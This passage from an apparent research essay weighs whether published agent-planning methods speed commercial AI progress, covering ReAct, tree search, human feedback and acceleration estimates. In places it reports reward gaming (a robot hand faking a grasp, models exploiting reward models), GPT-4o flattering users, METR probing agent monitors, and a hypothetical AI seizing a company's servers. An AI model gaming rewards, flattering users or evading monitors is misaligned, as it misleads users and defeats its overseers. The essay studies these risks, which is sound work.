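METR has since become much more open about agent design. In 2024 it described all four of its GPT-4 scaffolds and released code for two. Its 2026 comparison explains how Triframe chooses actions, which models work best with it, and what mistakes Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 make in commercial scaffolds. The information about mistakes is close to what ARC Evals held back in 2023.

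More of METR's work now takes place inside frontier developers, where it cannot publish as freely. In 2026 it released summaries of its pre-launch tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI looking for ways to defeat the systems that monitor the companies' internal agents. They found new weaknesses at both, which the companies can fix without making an agent better at planning.

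## Whether published planning methods reach commercial agents

The argument for staying out of planning research depends on companies using what outside researchers publish. If they don't, a planning paper can't speed up the development of commercial agents or make those agents safer.

A published method can reach a product in four ways. A company's engineers can write their own version from the paper or adopt the authors' open-source code. The company can also hire the authors, or train a model to do internally what the published scaffold made it do step by step.

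Adoption is documented if source code, official documentation or someone who built the product shows that the product uses the method. Influence is plausible if people or timing connect the paper to the product but outsiders cannot check whether the product uses the method. If a product only resembles the method, its makers may never have read the paper.

### ReAct and the basic agent loop

ReAct, the simple loop that METR uses in many of its tests, has spread furthest. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues let a language model write down thoughts between its actions. An agent that could previously choose only from a set of actions $A$ could now choose from

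$$\hat{A} = A \cup L,$$

where $L$ is everything the model can write in ordinary language. A thought changes nothing in the outside world. It only adds text to the model's input, which affects what the model does next.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, ReAct beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points, with only one or two worked examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for a model that reasoned without looking anything up. But invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of that model's sampled failures and none of ReAct's.

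The LangChain library's adoption of ReAct is documented. ReAct was among the papers that inspired the library. In Latent Space's *Language Agents*, a 2024 interview with ReAct's first author, Shunyu Yao, LangChain founder Harrison Chase explains that the library could offer a standard version of ReAct because the method worked with almost any tool.

The leading coding agents did not get the method through LangChain, however. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and a circulated copy of Anthropic's Claude Code. All eleven run some variation of the ReAct loop, but their developers wrote it themselves instead of importing LangChain or a similar framework.

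Whether they got the idea from the paper is harder to establish. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, describes a cycle in which the model produces a thought and an action, and the program carries out the action and returns the result. ReAct works the same way, but Bolin does not mention it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) classes both Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode as ReAct loops, but this shows only that they resemble ReAct. ReAct could plausibly have influenced Codex, because Yao was working at OpenAI when the company launched Codex in 2025.

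Developers have kept the idea behind ReAct but dropped the original prompts. Models now have built-in formats for calling tools, and Yao told Latent Space that people use ReAct more implicitly than explicitly. It is also unclear how much the thoughts contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in tasks such as ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, not to mixing thoughts with actions. A method's wide use is therefore weak evidence that it made agents much more capable.

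### Tree of Thoughts and other tree search

In Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023), a language model proposes several next steps, rates them, continues from the best and backtracks if that path fails. One test was the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles with this method, compared with 4% when it followed a single chain of reasoning.

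Despite that result, Chase thought developers used Tree of Thoughts less than ReAct or Reflexion because it is harder to build and needs much more computation. Yao thought it suited problems such as mathematical proofs, where one success in a hundred attempts is enough. A customer-service agent, by contrast, has to answer quickly and almost always be right.

Source code supports Chase's impression. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined 13 open-source coding agents and found tree-structured search in two, Moatless Tools and DARS-Agent. Moatless Tools had about 600 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and DARS-Agent had about 70, while OpenCode had 135,000. Both tree-search agents have to manage a separate version of the code for each branch. Moatless Tools keeps its edits in memory. To return to a branch, DARS-Agent resets the whole environment and repeats every earlier action.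 Seven of the 13 agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI, mainly use a plain ReAct loop. No major commercial scaffold has been documented using tree search.

A company could still use tree search in training. Yao suggested running slow methods such as Tree of Thoughts to produce good examples, training a model on them, and then using the model in a simple loop. Latent Space's hosts took OpenAI's hiring of Yao and Noam Brown, known for his work on poker-playing AI, as a sign of interest in such methods, but this is speculation, since OpenAI keeps its training private. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said its attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search had been unsuccessful, partly because a model writing text has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves.

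### Reflexion and self-critique

Reflexion began as a preprint by Noah Shinn, then an undergraduate, and Yao later joined as an adviser. In Reflexion, a model that fails a task writes down what went wrong and tries again with those notes in its input. Yao compares this to reinforcement learning, with written criticism in place of a numerical reward and a revised prompt in place of changes to the model's weights.

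Chase knew of no framework that offered a ready-made version of the idea, although developers used parts of it. Yao thought the main obstacle was finding a reliable judge. In programming, failed tests show the model that something is wrong, but in mathematics without tools, judging a line of reasoning can be as hard as solving the problem.

Aider is the closest match to a published method among widely used coding agents. After each edit, it can check the code for errors and run the tests, and it sends any failures back to the model up to three times. Rombaut calls Reflexion foundational to this kind of loop. Barbaste and colleagues treat Aider as a practical example of research on self-correction that has otherwise "stayed largely in the academic literature". But neither study shows that Aider's developers took the idea from Reflexion, and programmers were using failed tests to correct their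 code long before language models, so this evidence shows only a resemblance.

According to Yao, Reflexion led both OpenAI and Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, to approach its author, Shinn, who chose Sierra. The paper may therefore have influenced Sierra's products, though nothing public shows how.

### SWE-agent and its 100-line successor

SWE-agent, which a Princeton team including Yao released in 2024, gave models special commands for viewing and editing files. The team called this an agent-computer interface, on the theory that models, like people, work better with tools designed for them. Barbaste and colleagues credit SWE-agent with introducing the concept and note that Anthropic's advice to developers also uses it. SWE-agent may have influenced how Anthropic designs tools, but the shared term does not prove that it did.

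By the following year, the team considered most of its special tools unnecessary because models had become stronger (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026, *mini-swe-agent*). Their replacement lets the model use only an ordinary command line, yet it has scored more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

Lieret and Jimenez list Meta, NVIDIA, IBM, Essential AI, Nebius and Anyscale among its users. This is the best evidence here for the open-source route, but it is the maintainers' own account, and they don't say what the companies do with the code. The companies may mostly use it for testing and training. The maintainers recommend it for reinforcement learning because a model trained in such a simple scaffold is less likely to depend on the scaffold's quirks, and SWE-bench uses it to compare language models on equal terms.

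Code and design ideas also move between companies without academics' help. Codex copied the names of Claude Code's hooks, the points where users can insert their own commands, and can import Claude Code sessions. Alibaba's Qwen Code is a modified copy of Gemini CLI. After Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, a community project reimplemented its architecture and drew about 100,000 GitHub stars within days. A safety team that publishes a scaffold therefore adds to a large supply of designs that companies have already tested on customers.

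Some companies may have adopted published planning methods without leaving any public evidence, so nobody can trace every case. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) covers 80 approaches submitted to two SWE-Bench leaderboards. Most submissions came from industry, and the rules did not require submitters to explain how their systems worked.

### Shunyu Yao's move to OpenAI

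Yao developed an early version of ReAct for text adventure games in 2021, but it did not work well. During an internship at Google, he applied the idea to Wikipedia and simpler games, where it worked. By August 2024, he had finished his doctorate at Princeton and described himself on his website as an OpenAI researcher studying agents (Yao, 2024).

*Shunyu Yao*, an award profile from Innovators Under 35, calls Yao a core contributor to Operator, which controls a computer, and Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI released both agents in 2025. His hiring and his work on the products are therefore documented, but it is less certain what he brought to them from his earlier research.

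Yao argues in his essay *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning used to produce agents that were good at one game but couldn't transfer that skill to others. He says that training on large amounts of text gave models general knowledge, and that treating reasoning as a kind of action let them apply it to new tasks. He credits this combination for OpenAI's reasoning models, Deep Research and its computer-using agent. His account makes ReAct's influence plausible, but he has an interest in the conclusion and does not describe how OpenAI trained the products.

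Yao soon left OpenAI. KrASIA's *OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu joins Tencent* reported in September 2025 that the company had confirmed his departure. Tencent named him its chief AI scientist that December, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). Hiring a researcher may spread more than a paper does, because the researcher can also bring unpublished knowledge. Publication also makes hiring easier, as Shinn's case shows, so a safety researcher who publishes a good planner could end up helping a company build a better one.

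### Moving the loop into the model

Yao and colleagues had already shown in the ReAct paper that a model could be trained to behave as a scaffold would otherwise prompt it to. They collected 3,000 successful ReAct runs and trained smaller versions of Google's PaLM model to reproduce the thoughts and actions. The trained 8-billion-parameter model then beat every prompting method they tried on the 62-billion-parameter version, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method they tried on the 540-billion-parameter version.

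In *Introducing deep research*, OpenAI confirms that it trained the product on real tasks that required a web browser and Python, using the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, its first reasoning model. In training, the model learned to alternate between thinking and searching, which ReAct had used prompts to make models do. OpenAI does not credit ReAct, so ReAct's influence is again only plausible.

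Training a model on runs produced with a published scaffold is the hardest route to trace, because an outsider can read a scaffold but can't inspect a training run. It may also be the most important route. Thangarajah and colleagues showed that a model trained on planned runs kept most of the benefit after they removed the planning step. A company could likewise train a model on runs from any published scaffold that produces good ones, then delete the scaffold.

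### MuZero and language-model products

There is much less evidence that world-model research has reached language-model products. DeepMind's MuZero, first published in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. It looks ahead using tree search and three networks. One turns the current position into a list of numbers, another predicts what follows from a move, and the third suggests promising moves and estimates how well the game will go.

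MuZero has been used in a commercial service. In 2022 DeepMind reported that a version of it had reduced the data needed for YouTube videos by about 4% on average, by choosing how heavily to compress each frame. This adoption is documented, but YouTube and DeepMind have the same parent company, and video compression has little to do with agents that use language.

MuZero has no documented use in a language-model agent. Barbaste and colleagues divide coding agents into seven main parts, such as tools, memory and safety controls, and none is a world model. Coding agents also have less need for one, since they can often run a program to find out what it does. Julian Schrittwieser, MuZero's first author, later joined Anthropic, so the method could have influenced training there. But this is weaker evidence than in Yao's case, because no public account connects Schrittwieser to a product that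 uses his earlier method.

### Human feedback, a safety method that became standard

The clearest spillovers come from work that researchers did partly for safety. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an agent without writing down its goal. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to earn high scores from it. If the reward model gives behaviors A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

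$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. The safety argument was that people often write goals badly, and an agent may exploit the mistake. But agents could exploit the new method too. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

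OpenAI applied the method to language models in InstructGPT in 2022. On tasks that required relying on a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also much more useful because it followed instructions. Like model C in Hendrycks and Mazeika's comparison, it was both safer and more capable.

OpenAI then used nearly the same training for ChatGPT, and other developers adopted human feedback for their own assistants. No planning method in this section has documented adoption on that scale, though Christiano and Ngo disagree about how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success.

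Companies could also use the method to please customers. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The reward still came from human feedback, but it measured what users liked, which was not always good for them.

### OpenAI's process supervision for mathematics

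OpenAI's 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, tested a form of the process supervision that Ought had advocated. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model learned to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied the estimates to score a whole solution. Ten steps with a 98% chance each of being correct would score 0.82. If one of them had only a 20% chance, the score would fall to 0.17.

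For each test problem, the researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions and used the reward model to pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision was also safer, because it rewards reasoning that people approve of. Safety methods often make a system less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. The researchers described process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax" and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. They published the labels so that others could build on the work. People worried about spillover could read the same result as a warning, because the method was attractive for improving capability.

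Lightman was one of o1's main contributors, so the earlier work could plausibly have influenced OpenAI's reasoning models, but the company has not published its training method. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that a small mathematics model improved somewhat more when rewarded for individual steps than when rewarded only for the final answer. A year later, it listed rewards for individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts in developing DeepSeek-R1. Steps were hard to define and to check automatically, and the model could learn to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers for mathematics and code.

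Lightman and colleagues' work probably did less for safety at DeepSeek than they had hoped, and less for capability than critics would fear. DeepSeek relied on outcome-based training, which Reppert and colleagues had feared would prevail.

### How quickly scaffolds become unnecessary

About a year after SWE-agent's special commands were introduced, their designers found that stronger models could manage without most of them. Yao argues more generally in *The Second Half* that a new method for a particular task might improve results by 5%, while the next reasoning model improves them by 30% without targeting the task.

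Controlled tests give some support to this view. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a scaffold whose parts could be switched on and off individually. One part had the model write a plan and keep it up to date, and showed it the plan at every step. The plan helped weaker models succeed by keeping them working long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models succeeded about as often with or without it, but it made them cheaper to run by reducing repeated checks after the edit. The experiment tested only a written plan, so the stronger models may have been planning internally.

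Dividing work among several agents can even make performance worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and computing budget. When a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, adding others tended to lower performance. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. On financial analysis, teams did as much as 81% better because the agents could work on separate parts of the problem.

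Commercial scaffolds are still large, but mostly for other reasons. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an estimate that about 1.6% of the code in Claude Code concerns the AI's decisions, while the rest handles functions such as permissions, tools and memory. Barbaste and colleagues likewise found that most of the code in commercial agents does not help them complete tasks.

Some recent results favour elaborate scaffolds, but not all of them compare scaffolds on the same model. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out the current state of a company's projects, Claude Code scored nearly twice as high as a ReAct agent. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.5 and the ReAct agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference could be due to the model, the scaffold or both. Starace's tests kept the model the same, so they are better evidence that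 scaffolds can still matter.

If a new model makes a planning scaffold unnecessary, which may happen within a year, the scaffold hastens dangerous AI less than its first benchmark result suggests. It can still have lasting effects if it attracts investment or if developers train later models on its runs. Thousands of successful runs could help train even the model that replaces it. A team that wants to limit spillover should therefore consider this training data as well as the code.

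## Whether outside research changes the pace of progress

A company can adopt a published planning method and progress only slightly faster as a result, because its own researchers might have found the method a few weeks later. The counterfactual impact of research is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

### When someone else would soon have had the idea

Paul Christiano's main example is step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, which several people discovered independently within two months of GPT-3's release. He recalls in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that people at OpenAI had discussed the idea before the company trained the model. If four groups would each find a method at a random time over 60 days, the first would find it after 12 days on average, so a fifth group that published it on day one would bring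 it forward by only 12 days.

But people can have an idea long before it spreads. Christiano thinks chain of thought spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. Conjecture thinks progress was slower because few people knew about it. A prominent early paper could have brought widespread use forward by a year or more if Conjecture is right, but would have changed little until models improved if Christiano is right. Christiano adds that developers independently explored tools like LangChain and AutoGPT several times, and that such tools became popular before they really worked. This suggests that weak models held agents back more than a shortage of ideas did.

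A head start can also disappear. Suppose a method makes agents better, and another team would have found it 12 days later. After 12 days, agents are no better than they would have been anyway, so a dangerous ability that was due in two years arrives no sooner. The effect lasts only if the better agents speed up research in the meantime. If they made all AI research 5% faster, the 12-day head start would bring later advances forward by 0.6 days.

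Companies take longer to replace outside research in areas they neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, two about designs that are safe from the start, and none about risks from interactions between AI systems. These counts leave out unpublished work, so the paper also considered companies' incentives, one of which is that some safety research makes products more useful. Better planning does this, so companies would probably replace outside work on it quickly.

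### How much progress depends on ideas

Christiano doubts that any one idea matters much, but ideas together clearly do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same amount of computing power, has dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

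Good ideas also don't reach every company at once. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, those competitors have not rediscovered everything Anthropic knows.

Anthropic also guards its methods. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks a few research details could help even rivals with large research teams.

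Those ideas came from a leading developer, and outsiders' ideas may be less useful. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured public research's contribution by training small models with public methods and text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, public knowledge made training about 44 times as efficient in six years. Companies also publish research, so outsiders were not responsible for the whole gain.

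The largest of these experiments used one ten-millionth as much compute as a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and results at that scale can mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each input, might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A university team that saw only the 10% gain might abandon the idea.

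Outside researchers are less limited when they work on scaffolds, because they can pay to run a new planning procedure on the strongest commercial models. A new way of training models to plan is harder for them to test, because they would have to train a model themselves, and the result might not hold for a larger model.

### The scale of developers' own research

Outside teams are adding to a very large effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the company's researchers had coding agents working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI per day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

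By November, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median had risen to $2,400 per researcher per day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. An outside team of ten would need $6 million a year to match it at list prices. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some of the heaviest users reached $23,000 per day.

In October, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. People still set research priorities. In August, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

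Companies' spending on training agents is less clear. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's filings that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. The rest covers all research, model training and internal use, so it is only an upper limit on spending on agent training. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

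Companies can also move these resources quickly. In August, security restrictions on Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, cut the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of its class by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. This flexibility weakens the argument that companies would make the same discoveries on their own. Even if a company would have solved a planning problem itself, a published solution saves it some work, and it can move the freed researchers and chips to the next problem.

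### From research effort to days of acceleration

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a simple formula for the speed of AI research:

$$\text{speed} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, including help from AI, and $C$ is the compute available for experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the formula to interpret Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding previously took half of a researcher's time, and nothing else became faster, each researcher would now be about $8^{0.5} = 2.8$ times as productive. Research would then be $2.8^{0.55} = 1.8$ times as fast. Kwa warns that AI may write longer or less useful code, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

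Compute is tripling every year, which in this formula would by itself speed up research by about 64% a year. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half once the growth in research compute is included. Outside researchers bring labour and ideas but very little compute, so they add to the less scarce input.

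For a small outside team, the formula gives approximately

$$\text{days gained} = 0.55 \times s \times f \times 365,$$

where $s$ is the team's share of the field's research labour over a year. The factor $f$ is the fraction of its work that developers use and would otherwise have had to do themselves. The inputs below are invented, but they cover a wide range.

| Case | Share of research labour ($s$) | Fraction used ($f$) | Acceleration from a year's work |
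|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01% | 10% | 3 minutes |
| Middle | 0.1% | 30% | 1.4 hours |
| High | 1% | 100% | 2 days |

Even the high case probably overstates an ordinary team's effect. Greenblatt's exponent describes what he calls serial labour acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as AI being as useful to a company as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passes. Extra people in a separate organisation help less, because they duplicate some of the work and don't know what the company has already tried.

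An exceptional idea could do much more. At the current rate of growth, a method that made agents' time horizons 10% longer would advance progress by about 15 days, provided nobody else would have found it. A team with a 1-in-250 chance of finding such a method would almost certainly cause no acceleration, but its average effect would be 1.4 hours, the same as in the middle case.

The planning algorithm example used earlier to illustrate the accounting rule assumed four days of acceleration, which looks high for one project given these figures. Using 1.4 hours instead reduces the harm from 120 parts per million to about 2 and changes the net effect from −90 to +28. But the benefit also needs a discount, because the outside team removed little risk if a company would soon have built an equally safe planner. Independent discovery therefore weakens the case for planning research as well as the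 case against it.

The team's share of research labour is the hardest input for outsiders to estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate compute. Regular figures from several companies would narrow the range of estimates.

### Whether speed now costs speed later

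Even if outside research speeds up progress, the effect may not last. Christiano argued in 2023 that progress on agents would use up an overhang, meaning capability that nobody had yet drawn out of existing models. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, a later rush of investment could produce a sudden jump in capability. Working on agents sooner would leave fewer easy improvements for later.

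He saw a similar pattern in hardware. If AI companies bought every available chip, they could train larger models the following year. The next increase would have to wait until the manufacturer TSMC made more chips, and the one after that until it built new factories.

Christiano guessed that one day of acceleration from better agents would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments will take the problem more seriously. If $r$ is the number of days returned and $w$ is the value of a later day, the net value of speeding up by one day is

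$$w \times r - 1.$$

With his numbers, this is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$, so the gain and the loss cancel. But he was sympathetic to any value of $r$ from 0 to 0.9. The table gives the net value in present days for several combinations.

| Days returned later ($r$) | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
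| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If a later day is worth twice as much as an earlier one, acceleration is harmful when each day lost now adds less than half a day later, and beneficial when it adds more. Christiano thought a later day could often be worth much more than two earlier ones. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years before, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

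Conjecture's view that early progress compounds implies the opposite, but Christiano thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI supported him. He imagined people training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using many more chips that were much worse. He thought this would have reduced risk overall, because spending even more to go further would have been prohibitively difficult.

The value of $r$ also varies between fields. Its average over all kinds of progress is zero, because if everything in AI moved forward by one day, advanced AI would arrive exactly one day sooner. Christiano expected $r$ to be above zero in neglected areas, because investment in them can still expand easily, and below zero in crowded ones. A negative $r$ means that a day gained now leads to more than one day of acceleration in total. He placed most software research above zero and better chips well below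 it.

Agents were a favourable case in 2023 because companies had invested so little in them. They are now one of the most crowded areas in AI, so by Christiano's reasoning $r$ should be lower than his original guess and could be negative. Any later slowdown in progress must also come before the dangerous systems do, and if those are only a few years away, there is less time for it to happen.

### The planning-overhang argument

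*LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, an essay written when leading language models could plan and forecast but did not pursue goals, makes another argument for building agents early. If excellent planning tools already exist when the first goal-seeking AI system appears, the system can use them to decide what to do. This would undermine an earlier hope that the first such systems would be weak and bad at planning, so that their mistakes would be small.

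Suppose an AI system has the goal of gaining control of a company's servers but plans no better than a child. By itself, it would probably fail in an obvious way, and its developers would learn from the attempt. With access to an expert-level planning tool, it might succeed on its first attempt.

The essay therefore suggests that safety-motivated people might speed up agents and slow down tools that plan, so that agents arrive while those tools are still poor. By the same reasoning, safety work that makes a planning tool more reliable could do harm by improving the advice a dangerous agent would later get. This reasoning conflicts with the case for predictors that do not act, such as LawZero's Scientist AI, which would be an excellent adviser to any agent that gained access to it.

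Commenters raised two main objections. One was that a group that develops dangerous agents first cannot expect everyone else to stop when it stops, and that its research would remain available to people who want to go further. Another commenter wanted to prohibit goal-maximising agents and meet the demand with scaffolds around language models, arguing that people may be able to refrain from building such agents, as they have largely refrained from cloning humans.

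The argument has become much weaker since then, because companies now sell agents that use the same models as their chatbots. When a model becomes better at planning, those agents improve immediately, so there is little unused planning ability for a future agent to exploit, and little to gain by hurrying.

A different overhang may be growing in the compute that agents use on each task. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes models that keep improving when they get far more compute per task than they used in training. In some fields, it might be worthwhile to give a model 100 or even 10,000 times as much. Anyone with enough money could get these gains without a new planning method, so outside research on planning would do little to reduce the overhang in advance.

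### What has happened since 2023

Companies have invested heavily in agents since Christiano wrote, but Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons doubling about twice as fast as in METR's 2025 study. Progress might have slowed by now if the investment had used up an overhang. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. That slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

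This counts somewhat against a large value of $r$, but it is a poor test, because Christiano's claim compares the real world with one in which companies invested later. For example, if companies invest in agents early, time horizons might grow fourfold every year for three years, or 64-fold in total. If they wait, horizons might grow threefold in each of the first two years and sevenfold in the third, or 63-fold in total. Early investment would then have gained almost nothing by the end of the third year, even though people who lived through it would have seen only fast, steady growth.

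Training methods also changed at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. This training improved much more than tool use, so it could have sped up progress in agents even if nobody had worked on scaffolds.

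In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the acceleration came at different times for OpenAI and Anthropic. The rate at which OpenAI's models improved roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have got a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's coming later. If so, progress could slow once they have found the easy gains from this training, as Christiano's argument implies.

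In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists several explanations for Anthropic's recent jump. The company may have been catching up after falling behind. It may also have increased training compute by an unusual amount, which would make future capabilities arrive sooner, but it could not keep increasing compute at that rate. Models may have learned general skills for acting as agents, or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Progress would probably slow again after a one-time increase in compute, but not if AI were speeding up its own development.

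A better test would separate the stages of training. Kaplan has published a curve of how well Anthropic's models predict text before any reinforcement learning. If those predictions improved steadily while time horizons grew faster, the acceleration probably came from later training or from scaffolds. Researchers could then check whether gains from those sources shrink as companies spend more on them. Until someone does this, the evidence does not support speeding up agents now in the hope of slower progress later.

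### Spillover in a model of compute allocation

So far, acceleration has counted as a harm that each safety project either causes or avoids. In Gan's economic model, it is part of a company's larger choice about how to divide its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts. At first, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety 5% and customers 45%.

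Capability advances at a rate proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, so halving that compute reduces the rate to 71% of its original value. The company finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because the company's total compute keeps growing; with a fixed supply, it would be 7.5 months.

More compute for safety must come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of progress unchanged. In Gan's main scenario, taking it from customers and spending more of it early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan takes the 75% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

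Taking compute from capability research slows progress. This gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each new capability arrives, but it also means the company operates dangerous systems for longer. In the main scenario, the extra learning matters more. Each unit of safety compute reduces the danger by 25% more if it comes from capability research than from customers.

These results assume that safety research does not spill over into capability. If it does, moving compute from customers to safety also speeds up capability. Suppose the company moves ten percentage points of its compute this way, and safety research advances capability one-tenth as much as capability research does. This would speed up capability as much as adding one percentage point to capability research, which by Gan's figures would bring the end of the period forward by about 0.11 months, or three days.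 That is a small effect for such a large shift, but the spillover from a method for training better planners could be much greater than one-tenth.

Gan finds that uncertainty about spillover causes a further problem. A regulator might have to fix the shares of compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Without spillover, fixing them early works almost as well as choosing the best fixed shares after finding out. With spillover, the same shares can lead to different dates for new capabilities and different losses for customers, so the regulator does not know which shares are acceptable. In Gan's model, spillover makes a fixed commitment to fund safety research riskier, though it does not make the research a mistake.

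The model includes no outside researchers and assumes that the company always has compute to reassign. It still suggests that an outside team could usefully measure how much a planning or safety method improves general capability before companies commit large amounts of compute to it. A small trial would itself cause little acceleration, though Davidson's example suggests that it might miss effects that appear only at full scale.

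## Whether readable planners have proved safer

Even if outside research can influence how companies build agents, advancing readable planners makes sense only if readability makes agents safer. Nobody could test this properly in 2023, because agents such as AutoGPT barely worked. Companies now sell agents that work for hours at a time, so the predictions can be compared with what happened.

Paul Christiano's case for readable agents relied on three premises:

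- Developers would assemble agents from parts that people could read.
- Agents would become about as useful as people before they seriously gamed their objectives.
- Agents' written reasoning would show what drives their behavior.

The first two have held up badly. The third has done better, but training can undo it.

### How planning moved into the model

AutoGPT's code controlled when the model planned, acted and checked the result. A reasoning model learns through reinforcement learning to choose when to do each of these itself.

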